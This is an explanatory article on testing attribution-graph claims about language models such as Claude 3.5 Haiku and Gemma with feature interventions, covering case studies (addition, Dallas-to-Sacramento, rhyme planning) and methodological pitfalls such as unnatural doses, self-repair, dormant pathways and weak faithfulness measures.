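Errors also cascade from layer to layer, as they do in the full replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking edges because it limits these indirect effects.

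### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a good test case because anyone can work out how changing one digit should affect the answer. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it correctly completes with 95. They included "calc:" because it helped their smaller 18-layer model, and kept it for Haiku to compare the two models.

The graph shows parallel paths, not the school method of adding the ones digits and carrying a 1. One path computes the final digit, using features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9, and leads to features for sums ending in 5. Others estimate the size of the answer with low or moderate precision, using features such as those for numbers near 30, and lead to features for sums near 92. Together, the two sets of sum features promote features for sums ending in 95, and then the answer.

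Between the digits and their sum there is a group that Ameisen and colleagues call lookup table features. One of these is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Its input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, which limits what it can detect. For any feature of this kind, writing $f(x,y)$ for the input before the threshold,

$$f(1,4)+f(2,3)=f(1,3)+f(2,4)$$

A feature can't detect "the sum is 5" in a single step without also responding to some wrong sums. If its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 are both above the threshold, its input for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4 must be above it too. So there has to be an intermediate step. The network's own neurons work in a similar way, which is one reason to expect such a step in the original as well.

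The researchers could also check their labels more thoroughly than usual, because they plotted each feature's activity across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They had made numerous mistakes when they relied on ordinary text examples alone. For example, they labeled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. A feature for all sums ending in 5 would also respond to 7+8, so someone relying on the wrong label could have predicted the wrong effects.

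They then reversed each supernode in turn and measured what happened to the later ones.

| Suppressed features | What the graph implies | Result in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| "Ends in 6", on 36 | The ones-digit path falls and the magnitude path holds | As expected, and the answer becomes 98 |
| "Ends in 9", on 59 | The ones-digit path falls and the magnitude path holds | As expected, and the answer becomes 91 |
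| Approximate size of either number | The magnitude path falls and the ones-digit path holds | As expected |
| Lookup feature for 6 and 9 | The final digit becomes less certain | The answers spread over a range of 5 |
| "Sum ends in 95" | The exact answer becomes less certain | The answers spread over a wider band |

The answer 98 might mean that the network adds 9 to itself when the 6 is suppressed, but the model's answer when the 9 is suppressed doesn't fit that explanation. The magnitude path still gives a number in the nineties, and 9 plus 9 is 18, which gives the final 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should leave 6 plus 6, which is 12, so the model should have answered 92, but it answered 91.

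Ameisen and colleagues report both results and caution against relying too much on such numerology. The second result is evidence against the idea that the remaining digit is added to itself, but not against the separate paths. In both cases the ones digit changed and the tens digit stayed at 9, as expected if different features handle the two digits.

There wasn't much reason to expect digit doubling, because reversing the "ends in 6" features doesn't replace the 6 with a 9, and the graph has no path that would. If the disturbed network's wrong final digit had been random, it would have been 8 about one time in nine. If the researchers had published only the first result, readers would probably have found the explanation much more convincing than they should have.

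### Michael Jordan and two parallel paths

A test can also show how paths are arranged. The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. Its graph has two main paths. In one, the words "plays" and "sport" activate "say a sport" features, which promote basketball, football and other sports. In the other, "Michael Jordan" activates basketball features, which promote "basketball" and work against "football".

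If the network performs these steps in sequence, for example by first narrowing the answer to a sport and then finding Jordan's, suppressing the earlier step should greatly weaken the later one. If the steps run on parallel paths, suppressing either path should weaken the output but leave the other path mostly intact.

Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "Michael Jordan" and "sport" supernodes separately. Suppressing either one strongly affected the output but had comparatively little effect on the other supernode, which supports the parallel arrangement of the two. Suppressing the "basketball discussion" features between the name and the answer also strongly affected the output.

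The labels here are less precise than those for addition. The "Michael Jordan" supernode includes features for other celebrities, and one feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. The experiment therefore tests what the whole group does on this prompt, and doesn't show that every feature in it represents Michael Jordan.

### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

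In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then contribute to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model does take the two steps, though a shortcut operates alongside them.

The researchers first suppressed each group in turn. Suppressing "Dallas" reduced "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" reduced "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with words that weren't capitals. The different wrong answers are more informative than a fall in the probability of "Austin", because each fits the part of the question the researchers disturbed.

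Then they tried replacing the state. They drew another graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found a group of "California" features where the "Texas" features had been. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", California's capital.

This is a much more demanding test than suppression, because many kinds of damage could stop the model from saying "Austin", but few would make it say "Sacramento" while the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The result is good evidence that the network can use the U.S. state represented in these features to find a capital. It doesn't show how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut.

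Lindsey and colleagues also changed the model's answer by activating features for other places. When those places weren't US states, they sometimes had to activate the features more strongly, and they suggest that such features may fit less naturally into this mechanism.

### Testing where something happens

A claim may also be about the token position where a computation happens. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph contained "rabbit" and "habit" features on the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the second line.

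To test this, the researchers suppressed both groups of features and activated a "green" feature found in a different poem. They repeated the intervention at each position in turn. It changed the probability of the final word only when applied at the line break, which supports the claim that the model plans the rhyme there.

The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break, so suppressing them elsewhere unsurprisingly had no effect. Adding the "green" feature at another position is a better control, because it could have changed the last word but didn't. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, later work by Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning a rhyme. The model has to represent the word before writing it, and that representation has to affect which word the model writes.

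### The same tests on open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can run these experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but researchers can study the same questions in models whose weights are public. The main tool for this is circuit-tracer, a free library that draws attribution graphs and runs interventions. Anthropic credits the library to two of its research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, who worked with Ameisen and Lindsey.

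Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, using a CLT with 2.5 million features. They found Texas features in the Dallas graph and California features in the Oakland graph. They multiplied the Texas activations by −4 and set the California activations to ten times their original value. The original value was presumably the one on the Oakland prompt, since multiplying an inactive feature by ten would leave it at zero. They used constrained patching over layers 16 to 21, late enough for all the selected features to have an effect.

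| Next word | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | Not in the top five | 0.303 |
| San | Not in the top five | 0.112 |

In a different model with a separately trained CLT, the most likely answer changed as predicted. The replication still needed a strong intervention, and "Sacramento" got less than a third of the probability. The token "San" is ambiguous because it could begin the name of a city in either state.

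Hanna and colleagues also tested whether Gemma handles language separately from meaning. Gemma normally completes "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" with the Spanish word "baloncesto" (basketball). They set the "Spanish" features to −2 times their original value and kept them there while Gemma generated several words. It continued in English, with "basket for the Boston Celtics". Jordan never played for the Celtics, but the topic was still basketball, which is consistent with separate features for subject and language.

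This experiment used single-layer transcoders, whose features each write to only one layer. A single feature therefore can't cause the double counting that constrained patching prevents, but a supernode spread over several layers can if its earlier features affect its later ones.

The library calls the object that holds a network and its transcoders a `ReplacementModel`. This name could confuse a new user, because Hanna and colleagues describe the interventions as changes to the model under study, expressed in terms of its transcoder features. For each intervention, a user specifies the layer, token position, feature number and new activation. The library uses iterative patching by default, so anyone repeating the constrained tests has to select constrained patching.

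Users can also run some experiments without writing code. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, draws graphs for Gemma 2 2B and a version of Qwen 3 and lets visitors change the features in them. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists public CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. It also lists a separate training library from the research group EleutherAI for people with limited hardware. The documentation for a later copy of *circuit-tracer* also lists a CLT for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model, and single-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

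Most of these tools still treat attention as fixed, but in 2026 Neuronpedia added a method from the OpenMOSS group that includes attention in the graph. Researchers who use it to explain why a head attends to a particular word will have to let the attention patterns change when they test their explanations.

### Models that also read images

Researchers have extended circuit tracing to models that handle images, but they haven't always tested their claims on the original model. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 4B, which turns an image into 256 tokens and processes them together with the text. They trained a transcoder for each layer, adapted circuit-tracer to handle images, and grouped the features by hand.

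In one experiment, researchers gave the model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". They suppressed visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated features for Earth, which they had found by tracing the same prompt with a picture of Earth. The later features and the output changed to match Earth, much as "Austin" had changed to "Sacramento".

However, Yang and colleagues ran all their experiments on the model with its MLP blocks replaced by transcoders. They showed that this replacement model behaves consistently with its own graph. This is similar to compiling pseudo-code and running that instead of the original binary. The experiments could have succeeded even if the transcoders had learned a different mechanism from the original MLP blocks. The paper's conclusion that the circuits are "causally meaningful" is therefore well supported for the replacement model,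 but not yet for Gemma itself.

A test on the original should be possible with the same features. Yang and colleagues change a feature's activation from $z$ to a chosen value $v$ by adding its decoder vector $d$ to the residual stream $h$:

$$h \leftarrow h + (v-z)\,d$$

Someone could make the same change with Gemma's own MLP blocks in place and see whether the output still changes to Earth. This would probably take little time compared with the earlier analysis, since a single graph took 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor and working out what its roughly 1,000 features respond to took 20 hours.

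| Study | Network | Where the interventions run |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | An 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Original, with attention fixed |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Original, with attention fixed |
| Hanna and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Original, as they describe it |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B, with images | Replacement model |

Researchers have also applied attribution graphs to vision-language and diffusion models. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) follows paths from regions of an image to words in its caption, and finds that nouns and adjectives depend on a few relevant regions. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds a local replacement model for a diffusion model, which creates an image by removing noise in many steps. The replacement has to be fitted to one prompt and one of those steps. As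 with language models, it matches the original on that input by construction, so supporting a path in its graph still requires an intervention on the original diffusion model.

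## What does a successful intervention show, and what can it miss?

An intervention can expose an error that no comparison of outputs would reveal. Suppose two units in a network, A and A′, both equal 3 on all the data researchers have. A later MLP block copies A′ to the output, but the transcoder that imitates this block has learned to copy A instead. The block and the transcoder both give 3 every time, so the reconstruction error is zero, but the attribution graph shows an edge from A to the output that doesn't exist in the original network.

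The edge implies that setting A to 0 will lower the output to 0, but when a researcher does this in the original network, the output stays at 3.

| Change | Output of the original | Output of the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| A becomes 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A′ becomes 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Both become 0 | 0 | 0 |

More training on the same data wouldn't correct the transcoder, since A and A′ never differ in that data. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a possible remedy called Jacobian matching, which penalises a transcoder during training if its derivatives differ from the original's. Here the derivative of the output with respect to A is 0 in the original and 1 in the transcoder, so the penalty would apply even though the outputs match.

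The last row shows how the wrong graph could still pass. If the researcher's change happens to affect both units, the output falls to 0 as predicted. This could easily happen, because a feature's direction can overlap both units.

### Some confirmations come free

Some of a graph's predictions come true whatever the original network does. Suppose a source feature has an activation of 4, and the product of its decoder vector and a target's encoder vector is 0.5. The source then contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the target's input. If a researcher flips the activation to −4, the contribution becomes −2, so the target's input falls by 4.

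The researcher could have calculated this result without running the network, because the intervention adds a known vector to the residual stream and the target's encoder takes the stream's dot product with a known direction. The calculation doesn't involve any of the original network's MLP blocks, and two random directions with the same dot product would give the same result.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that, with attention frozen, direct effects between features are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that confirmation is guaranteed if the intervention ends at the layer where the target reads. Their interventions really test the indirect effects. Suppose the graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C makes a certain word more likely. Suppressing A is almost certain to reduce B, but C falls as predicted only if the original network's MLP blocks respond to the change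 as the transcoder would.

In the acronym experiment, suppressing "Digital" weakened the "say D_" features, but this was mostly to be expected because the graph connects the two directly. The fall in the probability of "DAG" was a better test. Suppressing a late feature is usually less informative than suppressing an early one. For example, a "say Austin" feature writes almost straight to the output, so suppressing it was bound to make "Austin" less likely. To avoid counting such predictable effects as evidence, researchers could calculate the direct effect first and report only how the result differs from it.

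### Choosing the layer, the factor and the group

Ameisen and colleagues describe their validation as "very coarse". A graph gives a separate numerical prediction for every edge, but the researchers usually change a whole supernode and check whether the activity of other supernodes rises or falls. They also typically try several layer ranges and use the one with the largest effect.

Some searching over end layers is reasonable, but picking the largest of many results favours the hypothesis. Suppose an irrelevant group of features has a 5% chance of producing a convincing effect at any one end layer. With 17 independent choices of end layer, the chance of at least one convincing effect is $1-0.95^{17}$, about 58%. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real figure would be lower, though still above 5%.

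Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layer range on one set of prompts and testing it on another. They can also publish the results for every range, as Ameisen and colleagues did for "Analytics", where they used the search to test a prediction.

The steering factor needs the same treatment, because the researchers chose it partly by what worked. When they added a feature that wasn't active on a prompt, they often made it much stronger than it usually is. Anyone who raises the factor until it has an effect should at least report the factors that had none.

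A control with random features would address both choices. For a supernode of six features, a researcher could draw 100 random groups of six from the features active on the same prompt and in the same layers. The researcher would change each group by the same overall amount as the supernode and search for the best layer and factor in the same way. If 30 of the random groups reduced "DAG" as much as the supernode, the original result would be weak evidence about acronyms.

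Grouping can also hide what individual features do. If two features in a supernode both start at 5, and one rises to 8 while the other falls to 2, their total is still 10 and a diagram would show no change. Or one feature in a group of six might produce the whole effect, while the other five merely have similar labels. Repeating the experiment with one feature left out each time would reveal this, but it would take more runs. Ameisen and colleagues say that, ideally, they would be able to predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other.

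### How far from normal is the changed activation?

A large change may put the network into a state that no text would ever produce, and its behavior there may have little to do with how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many intervention methods commonly produce such states. It cites the Claude 3.5 Haiku experiments, in which researchers multiplied some features by up to 15, as a possible example.

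The same paper calls an unnatural change harmless if it leaves the network on the same side of whatever boundary determines its behaviour, and pernicious if it moves the network into a region where it does something it wouldn't otherwise do.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a scale for the size of a change. They take two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it, and record a unit's activation on each. With $m$ for the midpoint of the two activations and $\Delta$ for the second minus the first, setting the unit to a value $v$ gives a dose of

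$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the unit at its value on the first prompt, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value on the second. Doses in between keep the unit between those two values. For example, if a neuron has a value of 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, these doses keep it between 2 and 4.

| Value the researcher sets | Dose | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
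| 4 | +1 | As on the true statement |
| 3 | 0 | Halfway |
| 2 | −1 | As on the false statement |
| 0 | −3 | Outside the range |
| −4 | −7 | Far outside the range |

Setting the neuron to zero here does more than remove it, because zero is well past the neuron's value for the opposite statement. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the size of the change in such experiments depends on the data and differs for every pair of prompts.

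Transcoder features differ in that most are at zero on most prompts. If a Texas feature is at 4 on the Dallas prompt and 0 on the Oakland prompt, setting it to zero is a dose of exactly −1, and multiplying it by −1 is a dose of −3. In the replication on Gemma 2 2B, Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10. If each group was inactive on the other state's prompt, the doses were −9 and −19.

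The Gemma result could still be genuine despite these numbers. If the features capture only part of what the network uses to represent a state, a very large change to them might be a moderate change to the whole representation. Testing the intervention at −1, using the natural values from both prompts, would help to check this. If the answer shifts slightly towards Sacramento there and the shift grows steadily with the size of the intervention, the large intervention is probably amplifying a normal mechanism. A sudden change at −15 would give more reason to suspect an artefact.

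Natural values for one feature don't guarantee a natural state overall. With Texas at zero and every Dallas feature still fully active, the network has a combination that ordinary text may never produce. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, therefore checks the changed activation as a whole. It records the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of a component's activations in ordinary runs, then measures how far the changed activation $a$ is from them:

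$$D=\sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

By default, the method flags any score above 2. A flagged change counts as pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference the experiment set out to explain, and harmless otherwise. Both rules look rough. In a space with thousands of dimensions, ordinary activations would also score far above 2, so it would be better to base the threshold on their scores. And a large effect isn't necessarily spurious, since we would also expect one if the hypothesis were correct.

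### When other components make up for the change

Removing a component can have a surprisingly small effect because others compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers knocked out one attention layer in a model recalling facts, another attention layer increased its effect on the answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the work to individual attention heads and to ordinary pretraining text. It found such self-repair in many later layers, but the repair was imperfect and noisy, and the amount varied between heads.

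A weak result from an intervention is therefore poor evidence that a feature doesn't matter. Ameisen and colleagues note the same risk for attribution graphs, where initially inactive components could become active and dampen the effect. Keeping attention patterns fixed may hide some of this compensation, because a head can't respond by attending to a different word.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much apparent repair comes from components that push against the main signal all the time. When an intervention removes the signal, this opposition disappears too, so the components' contribution rises, which can be mistaken for a response to the removal.

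A single removal can't tell a counterweight from a backup that switches on in an emergency. In this constructed example, the contribution of either one rises by 2:

| Strength of the main signal | Contribution of a counterweight | Contribution of a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Full | −2 | 0 |
| Half | −1 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 2 |

The counterweight and the backup differ in the middle row, where the signal is at half strength. The counterweight has already changed by 1, but the backup hasn't responded yet.

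Ahmad and colleagues ran this sort of test on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers changed those neurons by different doses and measured the contributions of other parts of the network. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 responded in a way that depended reliably on the dose, and 52 of those were counterweights.

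For each direction, the researchers fitted a straight line to the responses at three doses, then used it to predict the responses at two doses in between. The predictions explained 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This supports a gradual response over a sudden one for doses between +1 and −1, though the response levelled off beyond −1. The researchers tested only one task and had selected directions associated with words such as "true" and "false", so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

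A counterweight made of active features should appear in an attribution graph as a negative edge, and intervening on the main signal should release it as the graph predicts. A backup that is inactive on the prompt won't appear at all. If the output falls less than predicted, testing a few intermediate intervention strengths could help show whether something outside the graph has switched on.

### Can a dormant pathway produce the right answer?

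*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) raises the possibility that an intervention along some direction can make the output behave exactly as if a feature had changed, even though the network doesn't use that direction for the feature. The intervention does this by activating a pathway that is normally dormant.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 0 when a sentence's subject is singular and 2 when it is plural, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second can change the verb, but it is 0 on every real sentence, so the network gets the verb right some other way. The activation is (0, 0) when the subject is singular and (2, 0) when it is plural.

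A researcher suspects that the diagonal direction, which weights both coordinates equally, represents grammatical number. The sum of the coordinates fits this hypothesis, since it is 0 for singular and 2 for plural. To make the singular sentence look plural, the researcher moves along the diagonal until the sum is 2, which gives (1, 1). This activates the second coordinate for the first time, and the verb becomes plural. The experiment appears to confirm the hypothesis, even though the first coordinate has no effect on the verb and the second never varies in normal use.

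The dispute centred on distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that swapping its value between prompts has the desired effect. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the technical definition of an illusion was too broad because even intuitive, desirable explanations can meet it. They also argued that the illusions found in practice were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. They still credited the examples with pushing the field forward.

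Both sides seem partly right. Almost any direction contains some part that doesn't affect later layers, so finding such a part can't by itself discredit an explanation. The more serious problem in the constructed example is that the second coordinate never changes on real sentences. A researcher can check for this by splitting a direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't, and measuring how the first part varies on ordinary text. Makelov and colleagues didn't reject subspace patching altogether, and they explored what further evidence would show that a patched subspace is faithful.

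The claim about dormant pathways was still contested in October 2026, according to Ahmad and colleagues. The 2025 work on divergent representations covers a broader version of the problem, because triggering a dormant pathway is only one possible effect of an unnatural activation.

Interventions on transcoder features should be less likely to act through dormant directions than interventions on directions found by distributed alignment search, because transcoders are trained to imitate MLP outputs, not to make interventions succeed. But a decoder vector may still have a small component along a dormant direction, and scaling the vector by 10 scales that component too.

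### Attention, inactive features and error nodes

An intervention can refute an edge that a graph contains, but it won't reveal a mechanism that the graph leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues give an example where the graph omits the interesting part. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered B. The graph attributes this answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)".

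This may well be true, and suppressing the feature would presumably make "B" less likely, but that doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. The model's attention selected that option, and the graph treats attention patterns as fixed rather than explaining them.

The researchers found three features that seemed to activate on the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were crucial. The researchers suggested that the features help attention find the right option, but said this involved significant conjecture. The model might instead attach a shared marker to "B" and "1945" and use it to look up the letter.

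To test such a hypothesis, a researcher has to let attention patterns change. If the researcher holds them fixed, suppressing a feature that acts only by directing attention has no effect, whether the hypothesis is right or wrong.

It is possible to trace attention back to features in principle. Leaving out scaling, a head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is a product of the two residual streams with the head's query and key matrices between them. If each stream is a sum of feature vectors $d$ with activations $a$, the score splits into a sum over pairs:

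$$s_{ij}=x_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x_j=\sum_{u}\sum_{v} a_u a_v\; d_u^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,d_v$$

One pair might combine a "looking for an answer" feature at position $i$ with a "correct answer" feature at position $j$. The difficulty is the number of pairs. If 100 features are active at each position, every head has 10,000 pairs, and several heads may contribute to the same effect.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, presented a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds these interactions to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead breaks the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable parts. The parts found in language models include some for categories of meaning and some for binding, the kind of marker that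 might link a letter to its answer.

Other work on multiple-choice questions supports the view that attention is central, but doesn't specifically support the "correct answer" explanation. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) used activation patching to trace the choice of an answer letter to the attention mechanisms in a few middle layers. A LessWrong forum post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, challenges the explanation by comparing prompts that put the question first with prompts that put the options first. These models read from left to right, so when the options come first, a model can't mark one as correct while reading it. The author tested only Llama 3 models and looked at the attention heads with the largest direct effects, and concedes that a circuit of correct-answer features might rely on indirect effects or share the same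 heads.

Graphs also leave out inactive features. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, and that features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features stay inactive, but a graph of active features doesn't show that. The researchers found the mechanism by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Researchers could also suppress each active feature in turn and see which inactive ones become active.

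Error nodes are harder to deal with. A researcher could remove an error term's contribution from the original network to see whether it matters, but couldn't trace it further back. If the contribution matters a lot, the graph doesn't explain this output.

The simplified diagrams in papers omit still more. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't measure whether theirs were enough to produce the behaviour, because they had left out "boring" but necessary features, such as ones that recognise a maths problem. When researchers do measure this, the score can be low. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the circuits Marks and colleagues actually interpreted in earlier work had a faithfulness of 0.21, where 1 normally means the circuit accounts for the model's full performance on the task.

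### Testing a whole explanation

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests whether behaviour stays the same when an explanation predicts it should, whereas most of the tests so far look for predicted changes. An explanation implies that some inputs are interchangeable for a given component. The researcher replaces that component's activation with its value on one of those other inputs and checks that the behaviour persists.

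The graph for 36+59 implies that one path uses only the final digits. Its activations should therefore be the same for 36 and 86 in every respect that matters. A researcher can test this by copying the path's activations from a run on 86+59 into the run on 36+59. If the model still answers 95, the claim has passed the test. If the answer shifts towards 145, the path also carries information about size, which the explanation missed. Because the replacement values come from a real prompt, the researcher doesn't need to choose a scaling factor.

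Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such requirements into statistical tests. They studied circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, so researchers would have to adapt the tests for transcoder features. They used three strict ones:

- Equivalence: the circuit alone and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random example.
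- Independence: once the circuit is gone, how well the rest performs should be unrelated to how well the full model performs.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge that the researchers have added at random.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two were synthetic, with mechanisms that were known because someone had written them as programs. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models.

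| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Next variable name in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Who received the apple from John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| A year later than a given year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A pass here means only that the test found no fault, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their equivalence and independence tests would miss one. The failures are easier to interpret. About half of the edges in the circuit for later years, and about a fifth in the one for John's apple, could be removed without making the circuit less faithful.

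Even the two discovered circuits that failed every strict test were significantly more faithful to the model than random circuits containing 90% of its edges. The researchers conclude that these circuits are far from random, though they don't meet the ideal.

Their most relevant result for interventions concerns removing parts of a network, which they usually did by substituting activations from a slightly altered prompt. With this method, removing one of the two failing circuits did more damage than removing the complete model, which makes little sense if damage measures importance. The effect disappeared when they set activations to zero instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge the circuit. Ameisen and colleagues also cite work by Miller and colleagues, who found that faithfulness scores can depend heavily on seemingly minor details of the removal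 method. It is therefore worth repeating even a successful intervention with a second method.

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) sets out axioms for explanations that consist of a sequence of steps. The component equivalence axiom requires that no single step introduce too much error. The prefix replaceability axiom concerns replacing the network's early steps with the explanation's and letting the network continue from there. Checking each step separately isn't enough, because small errors can add up. The paper presents the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

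It also criticises a common measure from causal abstraction, a framework for comparing a network with a simpler model of it. The measure counts how often swapping internal values between inputs changes the output as predicted, but it doesn't directly check that the internal representations match. In the example with A and A′, a researcher who always swapped both units together would get a perfect score for either explanation.

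### Whose features does the test use?

Training a second CLT from different random starting values would make an intervention less dependent on the CLT that suggested the hypothesis. A researcher could find the Texas features with the first CLT, suppress them in the original network, and use the second to see what changed. Shabalin and Piotrowski found few close counterparts between transcoders, so comparing groups of features would probably work better than comparing individual ones.

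If the second CLT produces a different account, the first CLT's account may reflect its own mechanism rather than the original network's. Agreement is less conclusive, as it is with two decompilers, because both CLTs would have the same architecture and training data, and both might collapse a chain of Copenhagen features into one early step. Training a different kind of transcoder for the second test would help more, though it would still share the training data.

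Šekrst and Geld (2026) discuss how independent an intervention is in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The paper is mainly about a newer method from Anthropic, in which one copy of a language model describes an activation in English and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. They argue that successful rebuilding shows only that the description identifies the activation, and that the description could still be wrong about what the activation does. An intervention is a better test because, if the description is wrong about the activation's role, the effects it implies fail to appear.

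They use the Dallas experiment as their example of the best available standard, but they say the dependence on the substitute is "reduced and not removed". The answer "Sacramento" came from the original model, but the changed features belonged to the transcoder. They also think each graph takes too much human work for the method to be used widely.

They say that a CLT counts as faithful if its outputs match the original's, so two quite different mechanisms could be equally faithful. This criticism applies to how Ameisen and colleagues train a CLT, but not to how they define mechanistic faithfulness.

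Their more useful condition is that a good check must be able to refute the explanation, and the training that produced the explanation must not have been able to adapt to the check. Checking the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another hardly meets this condition, because the check can't fail. Checking the original network's next word after a knock-on effect does, because the CLT was never trained to predict what the original would do after an intervention.

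Even a fully independent result may leave a feature's label uncertain. Šekrst and Geld discuss experiments in which researchers steered a model and edited its prompts to study whether it knew it was being tested. These showed that some internal state differed between tests and normal use. That state could represent a belief about being tested, but it could equally represent artificial wording or the format of a benchmark. The manipulations would have the same effect in each case.

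The California features have a milder version of this problem. They made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento", which fits their label, but features that only promote the names of Californian government buildings and institutions would also produce that answer. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could swap the features into a prompt asking for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. If the features represent California, the answer should change from Houston to Los Angeles.

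## How often do claims from attribution graphs hold in the original model?

Published case studies can't show how often claims from attribution graphs hold in the original model, because researchers choose which cases to present. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also ran broader tests by removing every feature in a graph, one at a time, including the many nobody had singled out as interesting.

To compare the results with the graph, they needed one number for how strongly a feature should affect another through all the paths between them. They ignored the signs of the edges and divided each edge by the total of all edges into the same target. If $N_{ts}$ is the resulting share of target $t$'s input that comes directly from source $s$, the matrix of total influences is

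$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I-N)^{-1} - I$$

The first term covers direct edges, the second covers two-step paths, and so on. If feature P supplies half of Q's input and Q supplies 40% of R's, the path through Q adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to P's influence on R.

One test on 20 prompts set each feature to zero using constrained patching and measured how much later features changed relative to their original activations. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had an average Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, so features with more influence in the graph usually had larger effects in the original network. Influence also predicted changes in the output better than direct edges alone, which suggests that the longer paths in a graph contain real information.

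### What a correlation of 0.72 allows

A graph can have a high correlation and still be wrong about its most important edge. Suppose it ranks $n$ pairs of features by influence, and the pair at the top has the weakest effect of all in the original network. Every other pair is in the right order. The correlation is then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6}{n+1}$$

With 20 pairs this gives 0.71, almost the published figure, and with 1,000 pairs it gives 0.99. Someone who explained the output by the strongest edge would be wrong in both cases.

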